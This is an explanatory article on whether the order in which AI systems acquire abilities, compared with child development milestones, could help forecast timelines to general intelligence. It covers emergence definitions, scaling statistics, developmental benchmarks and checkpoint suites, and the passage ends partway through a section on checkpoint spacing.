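# Estimating Timelines to General Intelligence from the Order in Which AI Systems Acquire Abilities

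## The proposal and what it assumes

An AI timeline is an estimate of how long it will take to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at or above human level on nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasters usually work from trends in computing power, benchmark scores or surveys of experts. A less common approach draws on developmental psychology. Children acquire many of their abilities in a fairly regular order. If AI systems acquired theirs in a similar order, forecasters could see how far a system had progressed and judge how much remained.

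Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout on the forum LessWrong, proposed this method in a short note. He suspected that AI capabilities emerge in convergent orders, meaning that separately built systems acquire them in the same order. His first example was that language models seem to learn syntax (how words fit together) before semantics (what they mean). He also thought that agents with a memory, moving through a space, might acquire lasting spatial awareness at a predictable point. Part of this awareness is what psychologists call object permanence, the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. Turner suggested that AI might also follow the order seen in crows, humans and other animals, at least roughly and at least until general intelligence. If so, tracking AI's progress along that order would improve our estimates of timelines. Crows are on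 the list because biologists have given young crows object-permanence tests designed for infants.

Turner later quoted the note in a comment on *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a LessWrong post from 2 May 2023 (Barnett, 2023), and added a caveat. By then he thought that the order depended seriously on the kind of data a system learns from. In his view, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, had no spatial awareness. He expected milestones to be much less informative in a "spam LLM progress" world than in one where developers train groups of agents in simulated 3D environments by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). A commenter pointed out that the laboratory DeepMind had been very much on the second path, and the response was that this path was far less successful at the time.

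The caveat limits the proposal considerably. An infant handles objects for months before speaking, but a text-only language model only reads about them, so there is no obvious reason for it to acquire object permanence early in training. It might pass a late milestone in language and fail an early one in spatial reasoning. The analogy with animals is therefore most plausible for embodied agents and harder to apply to the language models that have driven most recent progress.

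### Training runs, checkpoints and loss

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its weights, which usually start at random values. A training run adjusts the weights in steps. At each step, a program feeds the network a batch of examples, measures its error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce that error. A language model's first and longest training stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Engineers measure its progress in steps or in tokens processed.

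Since the weights hold everything the network has learned, engineers can save a copy of them, called a checkpoint, partway through training. A checkpoint works like any finished model, so a researcher can come back years later and give the same test to the model as it was one per cent, ten per cent and fifty per cent of the way through, which is impossible with a child. Some developers publish their checkpoints, as with Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, credits such releases with making systematic study of training possible, and lists predicting later capabilities among the uses of checkpoints. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, arguing that a finished model is only a snapshot of a process and that a science of AI has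 to study the process.

The standard measure of that process is the loss, the model's average prediction error. Trott's *How a model got its weights* gives the example of a sentence that begins "I like my coffee with cream and". The model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. If the next word is "sugar", the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave "sugar". With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Averaging the loss over thousands of examples produces one number per step, and plotting those numbers against steps produces a loss curve.

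Loss curves mostly fall smoothly. Developers can predict a model's final loss reasonably accurately from its size and computing budget, as Biderman and colleagues note, but they are much less able to predict particular abilities. This is partly because the loss is an average, which could look the same whether a model learned parts of speech, simple constructions and word meanings all at once or at quite different times. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) separated the loss into groups of examples that improved together and found frequent breakthroughs that the smooth total didn't show. Finding the order in which abilities appear therefore requires testing for each one at successive checkpoints.

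Such testing has revealed one very simple sequence. In work that Trott describes, Tyler Chang and co-authors compared the predictions of small language models at successive checkpoints with tables of word counts. At around step 1,000, the predictions most closely matched the frequencies of single words. They then came closest to counts of two-word sequences, followed by three, four and five words. This is a developmental sequence in Turner's sense, although matching counts of five-word sequences is very different from any milestone on an infant's chart.

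### What "emergent" has meant

Turner wrote of the order in which capabilities "emerge", a word whose history can mislead. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Each point on their graphs is a separate model, plotted by the number of operations used to train it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion weights, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion weights and about 10²³ operations. The scale at which an ability appears is therefore not fixed, and Wei and colleagues themselves note that better training data, for instance, might lower that scale.

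Other writers have used the word differently. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) relays three further senses that Rogers and Luccioni found in the literature: a property that a model has without being explicitly trained for it, one that it learned from the pretraining data, and one that appears suddenly and unpredictably. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) also finds the first and third senses in use. The suddenness is disputed, since Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attribute many of the jumps in ability to the choice of metric. The definition by scale is still in use, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as the standard one.

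None of these definitions identifies when a model acquires an ability during its training. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) comes closer by using pretraining loss instead of model size. It defines an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Every checkpoint has a loss, so this definition can apply within a training run as well as between models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) applies the word "emergent" directly to training steps and reports that chance plays a large part in when an ability arises.

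The simplest definition of emergence is the most useful for Turner's purpose. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) define the emergence time of a task as the first training step at which a model's performance passes a chosen threshold, whether it improved suddenly or gradually. Ranking the tasks by emergence time gives the model's emergence order, which researchers can compare across models.

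### An earlier comparison, across model sizes

The idea that language models pass through stages like a child's predates Turner's caveat. In the 2020 LessWrong post *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, the user orthonormal compared OpenAI's first three GPT models, which had nearly the same design and differed mainly in size and training computation. GPT-1 had 117 million weights, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Training them took 1, 10 and 3,000 petaflop/s-days respectively. A petaflop/s-day is the computation done in one day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

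As the models grew, orthonormal saw them master grammar first, then sensible content, then tone. They also stayed on topic for longer, first within a phrase, then a sentence, then a paragraph. For comparison, the post listed stages of human development, including image tracking, object permanence, grammar, theory of mind (understanding that others have thoughts of their own) and executive functioning. It argued that a moderate number of such stages might cover everything needed for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. If so, some later GPT would get there through scale and refinement, without a new cognitive breakthrough. The post suggested that this might be GPT-6 or GPT-7, but orthonormal was very uncertain about the number.

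This resembles Turner's argument, but orthonormal compared three finished models of different sizes, whereas Turner's idea concerns moments in a system's development. A small model may never acquire an ability that a large one acquires early in training, however long the small one trains, so abilities could appear in a different order across model sizes than across the large model's training steps. Three models also give only two intervals, and training computation grew tenfold over the first and three-hundredfold over the second, which is a weak basis for guessing how much growth the next stage would need.

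### Three clocks

Much of the appeal of a developmental timeline comes from conflating three measures of time: progress through a training run (in steps or tokens), the calendar dates on which companies release each generation of models, and the age of a child.

Engineers can easily convert steps within a training run to days, because they know how many tokens their computers process per day. If one ability appears after 100 billion tokens and another after 200 billion, both might arrive in the same week on a fast cluster. That two-to-one ratio doesn't imply that if the industry took five years to reach the first ability, it will take ten to reach the second.

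The conversion fails altogether for abilities that no existing run has reached, including general intelligence. After a run ends, the next abilities depend on further training or on the next model, which may differ in size, data and training method. When they arrive depends on money, chips and research. Version numbers don't help predict the date, because a company chooses what to call GPT-5 or GPT-6.

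Converting a child's age into an amount of training is harder still. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) write that there is no one accepted mapping from model training to developmental time, but they offer a rough one. They trained models to match words to objects, using 2,441 hours of video from cameras worn by 48 young children. They assumed that a child is awake 4,000 hours a year and hears 697 utterances an hour, or roughly 2.8 million a year. At that rate, the videos cover about seven months of a child's waking life.

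The best model chose the right picture out of four on 81.6 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Twelve-month-old children, who have had more hours of experience than the model, recognise few of the words, but after that age they improve far more steeply than the models do. No single rate for converting hours of experience into age fits both the model's early lead and its slower improvement. The figure of seven months also understates the best model's training, because its visual system had already trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet. Frank and colleagues also caution that each model saw its examples repeatedly and in random order, so the curves show the effect of more data and do not literally trace development.

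A companion result puts a number on the mismatch. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model of vocabulary growth to records of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In the model a child's ability at age *t* is

θ(*t*) = ξ + κ log(*t*/*a*₀) + log *H*

where ξ is the child's baseline efficiency, *a*₀ is a reference age and *H* is a constant for waking hours. The odds that the child says a particular word are *e* raised to the power θ minus the word's difficulty. It follows that doubling the child's age multiplies those odds by 2 to the power κ. If each hour of listening always counted the same, κ would be 1 and the odds would double. The fitted values ran from 10.6 to 13.3, and even the lowest of them multiplies the odds by about 1,550.

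When Frank trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard, the comparable figure for individual words was near 1. The child data are parents' reports, and a good fit does not establish why children speed up. But if the pattern holds, a year of childhood does not correspond to a fixed amount of text. A child and a model could learn the same ten words in the same order but with quite different gaps between them.

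### Four assumptions

With the clocks apart, the inference from milestones to a timeline rests on four assumptions.

1. Different systems share an order. Wherever abilities A and B both appear, A comes first. For the version with crows and children, the order has to hold across species and machines as well as between one machine and another.
2. Researchers know the order as far as general intelligence. A reliable sequence of infant abilities is not enough if nobody can say what lies between its last entry and AGI.
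3. Testers can find a system's position in the order. This requires tests that measure the intended ability, and it requires the system's passes and failures to form a sensible pattern. A model that passes milestones one, two and five and fails three and four has no single position.
4. Position converts into time. Somebody has to know how long the remaining steps will take on the calendar.

Turner's caveat most directly affects the shared order, and therefore also the ability to find a position in it. The fourth assumption is easy to overlook because it is almost automatically met for children. Pediatricians have watched many children grow up, so they know the typical age for each milestone as well as the sequence. There is no comparable population of AI systems that have already reached general intelligence.

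An invented example shows how much depends on this. Let there be five milestones: (A) searching for a hidden object, (B) using a tool, (C) recognising that someone else holds a false belief, (D) carrying out a year-long project unaided, and (E) general intelligence. Grant that every system acquires them in this order, that the list is complete and that the tests are perfect. A certain AI system passes A, B and C and fails D and E. The observer now knows that D comes next and E after it. Here are three futures that fit everything the observer knows:

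| Future | Time from now to D | Further time from D to E | Total time to general intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps get shorter | 6 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| Steps stay even | 2 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| Last step is long | 2 years | 30 years | 32 years |

Better tests of the order in which AI systems acquire abilities would not help to choose between timelines that share the same order. If abilities D and E are still to come, in that order, it follows only that D will arrive after today and E will arrive after D. Both statements remain true however long or short the intervals are, so no amount of evidence about order alone can determine a date.

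The list is an ordinal scale, which ranks the milestones but does not measure the distance between them. Passing three of the five milestones therefore does not show that the system is 60 per cent of the way to general intelligence. If a psychologist divided the search for hidden objects into four finer stages, the same system would have passed six milestones out of eight, or 75 per cent, with no change in what it can do.

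A position in the ordering still has some value without a date. As long as systems fail D, the observer can conclude that E has not arrived, and a pass on D would be a reason to pay closer attention. This is perhaps enough to support Turner's modest claim that the ordering could help us estimate timelines better. Estimating whether D would give three months' warning or thirty years' requires evidence about pace, such as the dates on which earlier systems passed earlier milestones and a reason to expect the later intervals to resemble the earlier ones.

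## Choosing the milestones

A useful list of milestones has to reach general intelligence and be cumulative, so that any system that passes a late item has also passed the earlier ones. Each item needs a pass mark, and people of known ages need to have taken the same test, so that a system's pass can be compared with human performance at different ages.

No published set of tests meets all these conditions. Tests from developmental psychology are ordered, and some include children's scores, but they only cover abilities well short of general intelligence. Frameworks built around adult abilities extend to general intelligence but don't put the abilities in order.

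### Checking that a list is cumulative

Social scientists call a cumulative list a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman. On a perfect scale, a person's total score shows exactly which items they passed. If five arithmetic problems form such a scale, anyone who scores three has solved the three easiest and failed the two hardest.

Psychologists have found approximate scales of this kind in children. *Same or different?*, a study of theory of mind in children with and without disabilities, describes a five-task scale that Wellman and Liu introduced. The tasks test, from easiest to hardest, whether a child understands that people can want different things, that they can believe different things, that someone may not know what others know, that someone can hold a false belief, and that people can hide their emotions. Some two-year-olds pass the first two tasks, while primary-school children still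 have trouble with the last. Autistic children answer in a different pattern, so the order partly depends on who takes the test, even among humans.

Suppose that four AI systems take a five-item test, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

| System | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
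| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Systems A and C both have a total of three, but A has not passed items 2 and 3. The ideal pattern for a total of three is C's, and A departs from it on four items. The usual measure of fit is the coefficient of reproducibility:

1 − errors / total responses = 1 − 4/20 = 0.80

The customary minimum is 0.90, so this list fails. But as Linacre (2000) points out in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, researchers count errors in different ways. Guttman's own method, which *Stochastic Guttman Order* describes, draws each test-taker's line where it gives the fewest errors. If A's line falls after item 1, its only errors are the passes on items 4 and 5. Reproducibility rises to 1 − 2/20 = 0.90, and the list qualifies as a scale. However, a line after item 5 also gives two errors (the failures on items 2 and 3), so the method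 fits A equally well near the bottom of the scale and at the top.

Linacre's simulations also showed that reproducibility depends on how widely the test-takers differ in ability, and that a value of 0.90 implies a wide spread. A researcher could therefore raise the coefficient by adding some very weak and some very strong models to the sample, without making A any easier to place.

Researchers therefore often use a second statistic to check that the fit is better than chance. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills*, a study of typically developing infants and autistic children, sets a minimum of 0.50 for this statistic alongside the usual 0.90 for reproducibility. The study also merged tasks of similar difficulty, counting a pass on either one as a pass, which left a scale of four stages. Merging makes sense if children learn two skills at about the same age, but it hides any variation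 in which skill comes first.

Real test-takers make slips and lucky guesses, which a perfect Guttman scale does not allow for. The Rasch model, a common alternative, replaces certainty with probability. If a person has ability θ and an item has difficulty δ, the chance of a correct answer is

*P* = *e*^(θ − δ) / (1 + *e*^(θ − δ))

A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is two units higher succeeds about 88 per cent of the time. The model therefore allows for an occasional unexpected failure. But because it assigns each test-taker a single ability, it cannot properly describe a system that reliably passes the hardest items and reliably fails easier ones.

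### Infant tests rebuilt for machines

Because an eleven-month-old can't say what it expects to happen next, psychologists time how long it looks at an event, on the theory that infants look longer at things they didn't expect. Engineers can run a similar test on a neural network by measuring its prediction error.

Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, made this comparison with the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, six tasks in which simple shapes move around a grid. In one task, a shape repeatedly moves to the same one of two objects, and then the objects swap places. Infants looked longer if the shape went to the other object, which suggests they expected it to want a particular object. The three neural networks in the study showed the opposite pattern, with larger prediction errors when the shape went to the same object in its new location.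 Infants also looked longer when a shape that had always taken efficient routes made a needless detour. The networks had no comparable expectation of efficiency.

The networks had trained on thousands of videos of similar shapes, so their failure does not show how a large general-purpose model would perform. The infant results are also hard to use as a baseline. Stojnic and colleagues collected 288 responses, with 47 to 49 infants on each task. The infants showed no surprise when a shape went to fetch a key it no longer needed. Across all six tasks combined, they did not look significantly longer at the unexpected outcomes. Even the clear results are group averages, but a cumulative scale requires knowing which individuals passed which items.

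Moore, Oakes and colleagues, in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, describe PIAGET, a larger collection of tests built for a programme on machine common sense at DARPA, the US military's research agency. An AI system watches a short video and reports whether the events in it are plausible. The object-permanence test varies three things: how familiar the object is, how it moves, and whether it vanishes, appears from nowhere or behaves normally. Each has three versions, giving 27 combinations. Testers can therefore see whether a system fails because it lacks the concept of object permanence or because, say, it can't follow movement in depth.

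In a related test, the AI systems judged whether objects followed continuous paths. They tended to do better on plausible scenes when nothing blocked their view of the object. They also did better when it moved in a straight line than when it flew in an arc. All of them mistook plausible scenes for implausible ones more often than the reverse. A program that called every scene implausible would catch every violation, so a pass mark has to count plausible scenes too.

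For human norms, Moore and colleagues draw on earlier infant research, which found sensitivity to many such violations by twelve months. That research does not always give a simple order of difficulty. For example, infants are more likely to notice an object vanishing than one appearing from nowhere, while adults show the opposite pattern.

### Tests graded by developmental stage

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided childhood into stages, each with abilities that the previous one lacked. Many psychologists have since given up strict stages, partly because they could not agree on the ages. But *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) defends the broader idea that children build complex abilities on simple ones. Language models can solve a hard problem and then fail when someone changes a small detail, and Luo and colleagues suspect that they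 fail because their complex abilities are not built on simple ones.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, belong to the same research effort and tested the idea with a benchmark called CoreCognition. It contains 1,503 questions, with images or videos, about twelve abilities:

- Five come from Piaget's sensorimotor stage, in infancy. They include object permanence and the knowledge that a thing can look different without having changed.
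- Four come from the concrete operational stage, in middle childhood. They include seeing a scene from someone else's viewpoint and knowing that spreading out a row of coins does not add to their number.
- Three come from the formal operational stage, in adolescence: understanding intentions, mechanical reasoning and tool use.

Li and colleagues tested 230 models. Among the leading ones, OpenAI's o1 had the highest average, 74.9 per cent, against 87.0 per cent for people. The people were online workers, not children, so the scores cannot give o1 a developmental age, but they can show whether its abilities are cumulative. Suppose a model passes an ability if it scores no more than five points below people. o1 then passes one of the five sensorimotor abilities, one of the four concrete operational ones and all three formal operational ones. It scored 57 on object permanence, where people scored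 88, and 98 on tool use, where people scored 92. If its abilities were perfectly cumulative, its five passes would be the five sensorimotor abilities. o1 departs from this pattern on eight of the twelve abilities.

Seven of the nine earlier abilities improved less with model size than the formal operational abilities did, and the ability to take another's viewpoint got worse. Adding a short description of the concept to the question raised average accuracy by over 6 per cent, which could be enough to raise a model's score above a pass mark.

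How much this matters depends on whether machines have to build their abilities the way children do. Luo and colleagues accept that their explanation depends on some similarity of this kind. If a machine can learn to understand intentions without first learning to see from another's viewpoint, its failure on the early milestone is no reason to doubt that it has the later ability. But the human order is then also a poor guide to what the machine will learn next.

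*BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the visual tests in the NIH Baby Toolbox, a standard assessment for children aged 1 to 42 months, into ten tasks for AI models. The tasks include counting up to 12 objects, matching words to pictures and choosing the larger of two groups. GPT-5 averaged 87.6 per cent, close to the adult volunteers' 93.0 per cent, but on counting it scored 69.1 per cent and the adults 99.1 per cent.

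These results show why one pass mark for every task is a bad idea. If the pass mark were 80 per cent, GPT-5 would fail counting. It would also fail the hardest version of a task about where an object went after leaving the picture, on which it scored 62.9 per cent, but so would the adults, who scored 63.6 per cent. A model would score 50 per cent by guessing which group is larger, but the same score on counting would be well above the 8 per cent or so expected from guessing.

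It would be better to set the marks from children's scores, but Wang and colleagues don't have them yet and expect their ongoing survey of children to take a couple of years. Adapting the tests for machines also weakened their link to age. According to the supplement to *BabyVLM-V2*, the Baby Toolbox converts a child's answers on the picture-vocabulary test into an estimate of ability for that age. The machine version records only the percentage correct.

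Wang and colleagues also trained a small model, first on video from cameras worn by three infants and then on most of the tasks. It correctly chose the larger group 99.7 per cent of the time in the version with artificial images, slightly better than the adults. It scored close to chance on two tasks it had not been trained on, although one of them closely resembled the counting task. Training on particular tests had enabled the model to pass them without giving it the broader ability that passing would suggest in a toddler.

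### The uneven profile

AI systems can now prove theorems that professional mathematicians had not proved. But in 2026, researchers have repeatedly found that leading models fail at tasks young children can do.

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with children. It tested models on six tasks that 1,547 children aged five to twelve had taken in Colombia, Canada and Germany. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every retained maths question correctly. Every model scored close to chance on mental rotation, which requires choosing between a rotated copy of a shape and its mirror image. Even the best models struggled to complete visual patterns.

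The order differed within tasks as well as between them. Compared with the models, children were better at addition and worse at fractions. Children also rotated flat shapes more easily than solid ones, while the reverse was true of models. A researcher who used "arithmetic" or "mental rotation" as a single milestone would miss these reversals.

Other tests from the same period found similar weaknesses in vision:

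- Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, wrote 388 questions about tracing lines, spotting differences and similar skills that need little language. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7 per cent and adults 94.1 per cent. In a pilot study, the model was about 20 points behind six-year-olds. The news site The Decoder, in *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, notes that the best score for counting blocks in a 3D picture was 20.5 per cent, while people got them all right.
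- *KidVis* (2026), which aims at the visual abilities of a six-year-old, gives GPT-5 a score of 67.3 and people 95.3.
- On a test of reading clocks with hands, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* gives 50.6 per cent for the best model, GPT-5.4, and about 90 per cent for people.

Such gaps can close quickly. LLM Stats' *BabyVision* leaderboard lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 at 68.5 per cent on Chen and colleagues' test, almost 19 points above Gemini's result from January 2026 but still about 26 points below adults. The other 2026 results mostly date from the first half of the year, and developers have released stronger models since. Those results are evidence of an uneven profile at the time, but any one of the gaps may have closed by now.

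If the next model passes mental rotation, AI will still have departed from the human order, because it will have mastered school mathematics first, whereas a child makes progress on both together. A late pass on an early milestone is as much of a problem for a forecaster as a failure, because the list did not predict what came next.

### Frameworks based on adults

Another approach is to begin with the endpoint. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

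Under their proposal, testers would give an AI system many tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then calculate the percentage of adults the system outperformed on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample across the range of human cognition, and one in the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it. A serious weakness in even one faculty would probably prevent a system from doing some things most people can do.

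This gives the list a fairly precise endpoint, but the framework is still mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical systems and give no scores for real ones. They find large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They mention *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) among earlier attempts to measure progress. In their view, existing efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

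A more basic limitation for Turner's purpose is that the framework does not order its ten faculties, for example by putting attention before reasoning or memory before planning. A profile can show which faculties fall short of the adult median, but not which one will reach it next.

### Whether intelligence fits on one line

Any list of milestones that ends in general intelligence depends on the assumption that a system can have more or less intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject this assumption. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general if it works for a broader range of goals and environments. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to sort them into types or weight each type. An overall score therefore depends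 on the chosen weights, and equally reasonable weights could produce a different ranking.

A hypothetical system X might score 95 in mathematics and 50 in spatial reasoning, while system Y scores 70 and 80. With equal weights, Y leads 75 to 72.5. If mathematics counts double, X leads 80 to about 73. The ranking depends on the weights, so further testing of X and Y could not settle which is more intelligent.

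A defender of the single scale might answer that a machine can be at the human level overall without resembling a human, just as climbers can pass the three-quarter mark of a mountain by different routes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman strengths with errors that few people would make. On this view, neither a high IQ score nor a bizarre failure is enough to establish whether a system has general intelligence. Humans are fooled by optical illusions, and that doesn't prove they lack it.

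The best reply is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale discards a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated. If the correlations are strong, one number might summarise a model quite well. Li and colleagues compared the models' scores on the twelve core abilities with their scores on 26 public benchmarks. The core abilities, except for taking another's viewpoint and intuitive physics, strongly predicted performance on nearly all the benchmarks. In Tan and colleagues' tests, larger models were generally more accurate across tasks. Composite measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, depend on this kind of correlation.

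A broad common factor may therefore explain much of the variation between models. But some of the correlation between abilities comes from comparing very small models with very large ones, which differ on almost everything. Li and colleagues also found that object permanence, spatial understanding and a grasp of continuity were only weakly correlated with most later-stage abilities.

Correlations between models cannot reveal an ability that every model lacks. If every model scores at chance on mental rotation, the task contributes almost nothing to the differences between models, so a common factor can fit the data very well without accounting for it. Such a factor is therefore much more useful for deciding which of two models is more capable than for estimating how far either is from a human.

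Burnell and colleagues' framework partly removes the need to choose weights, because a system must beat the median on all ten faculties and so cannot make up for poor memory with excellent reasoning. The testers still have to decide which tasks belong to each faculty and how to combine them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would probably also object that these are just the faculties humans happen to have.

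### Where the scales stop

Even a sound scale can end too early. The Uzgiris–Hunt scales, which researchers have also used on animals, stop at about age two, and the other developmental tests don't reach adulthood either.

| Test | Level it is aimed at | Who set the human baseline | Model result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby Intuitions Benchmark (Stojnic and colleagues) | 11 months | Infants of that age | Three specialised networks failed to match infants |
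| PIAGET (Moore and colleagues) | Infants and toddlers | Earlier infant studies | Weaker when objects passed out of sight |
| Toolbox tasks (Wang and colleagues) | Up to 42 months | Adult volunteers (93.0%) | GPT-5: 87.6% |
| LEVANTE-bench (Tan and colleagues) | 5 to 12 years | 1,547 children | GPT 5.3: 100% in maths, near chance on mental rotation |
| CoreCognition (Li and colleagues) | Infancy to adolescence | Online workers (87.0%) | o1: 74.9% |
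| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Adult | Adults with upper secondary education (planned) | None yet |

If a system passes every item on an infant scale, the scale cannot show whether it has the abilities of a two-year-old or a professor. Tan and colleagues had a version of this problem in mathematics. They wanted to compare which questions were hard for children and which were hard for models, but they could not do this for GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because both models answered every question correctly.

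The obvious solution is to join several tests end to end, from infancy to adulthood, but some of the same people would have to take neighbouring tests. Otherwise, nobody would know whether the hardest item for toddlers was easier or harder than the easiest item for schoolchildren. Tan and colleagues similarly warn that comparisons between tasks may mean little if each task was calibrated on a different group. Even a complete human sequence would end with an ordinary adult. It would not include intermediate steps particular to machines, such as working unaided for a month, unless somebody added them and found out where they belonged.

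### Test items in the training data

Language models train on published text, which includes developmental psychologists' experiments. A model might answer a question about a hidden ball correctly because its training data included a psychology textbook that describes the test. This problem, which researchers call contamination, is especially harmful to a study of emergence order, because the first checkpoint to pass a test may just be the first one saved after the model was trained on the answer. Famous experiments are likely to appear in the training data most often, so contamination can change the order in which abilities seem to emerge as well as raise the scores.

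Several of the tests described here may be in models' training data. Moore and colleagues have made all their test scenes public, and Chen and colleagues collected their images from the internet and released their questions. Including images in a test protects against this less than one might expect. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model scored 42.9 per cent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, without seeing the images.

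One defence is to keep the questions secret. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test sets and an independent party to check the tasks and the results. Another is to produce new questions that test the same idea, as Stojnic and colleagues did by generating their videos with a program. New questions prevent a model from memorising particular items, though it could still learn a trick that works on all items of that type.

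Li and colleagues tried to detect such tricks directly. They altered the image or video in 45 of their questions to reverse the correct answer, but kept the wording the same. A system that understands the concept should do about equally well on both versions, while one that relies on familiar patterns should pass the original and fail the altered one. People scored about equally on the two versions, but almost none of the models did. Some of the largest and strongest models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions, so testing them only on the originals would have made them appear to have abilities they lacked.

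## Saving and scoring checkpoints

After choosing the milestones, a researcher has to date them within a training run. This means choosing which checkpoints to save, testing them, deciding what counts as emergence and working out how uncertain each date is. Choices at any of these steps can change the apparent order of the abilities as well as their dates.

### Public checkpoint suites

Training even a mid-sized language model is expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing time for its model with 32 billion weights would cost about $2.75 million. Most studies of emergence therefore use checkpoints that developers have published.

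Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the *Pythia* suite for this kind of study. They trained models of eight sizes, each once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. For each version of the Pile, they trained every model on the same text in the same order, so the text can't explain a difference in timing between two sizes. Each training step processed about 2.1 million tokens, so 1,000 steps processed about 2.1 billion.

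| Suite | Sizes (weights) | Published checkpoints | Drawback for dating abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 154 per model: steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 steps to 143,000 | Only 300 billion tokens of training |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | 267 for the smallest model, plus a separate early set | Coverage of the earliest steps varies by model |
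| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | All intermediate checkpoints, from every stage | Nothing between step 0 and step 1,000 |
| LLM360 | 7 billion (Amber and Crystal) | 360 for Amber | Amber's files have serial numbers, not step numbers |

The OLMo models come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The count of 267 is from *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). *When Probing Accuracy Saturates* (2026) uses the early set, which has 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps, or about 76 billion tokens. LLM360's two models are useful as a pair because Amber was trained mainly on ordinary language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code.

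Published checkpoint files can contain mistakes. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that 10 of the 40 checkpoints it used from BLOOM, a multilingual model, were byte-for-byte duplicates. The study dropped both checkpoints in each pair because nobody could tell which step number was correct. To a researcher who had not compared the files, the model would have appeared to learn nothing between the two steps.

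Outsiders can't score the checkpoints of the strongest models, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to finished systems and keep the checkpoints to themselves. Someone who tests one of these systems can do so only after post-training, doesn't know how many tokens it was trained on, and can't search its training data for the test questions. Developers of open-weight models publish the final weights but often little else. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a strong Chinese model, came without its base model, the version from before post-training.

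The largest fully open models in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison have 70 billion weights, so public knowledge of the order in which abilities emerge comes from models well behind the leading ones.

### How far apart to save

Testing checkpoints shows only the interval in which a model reaches the pass mark for an ability. If the model fails at 100 billion tokens and passes at the next checkpoint, at 150 billion, it reached the mark somewhere in between. Two abilities that reach the mark in the same interval are tied, even if one did so 40 billion tokens before the other.

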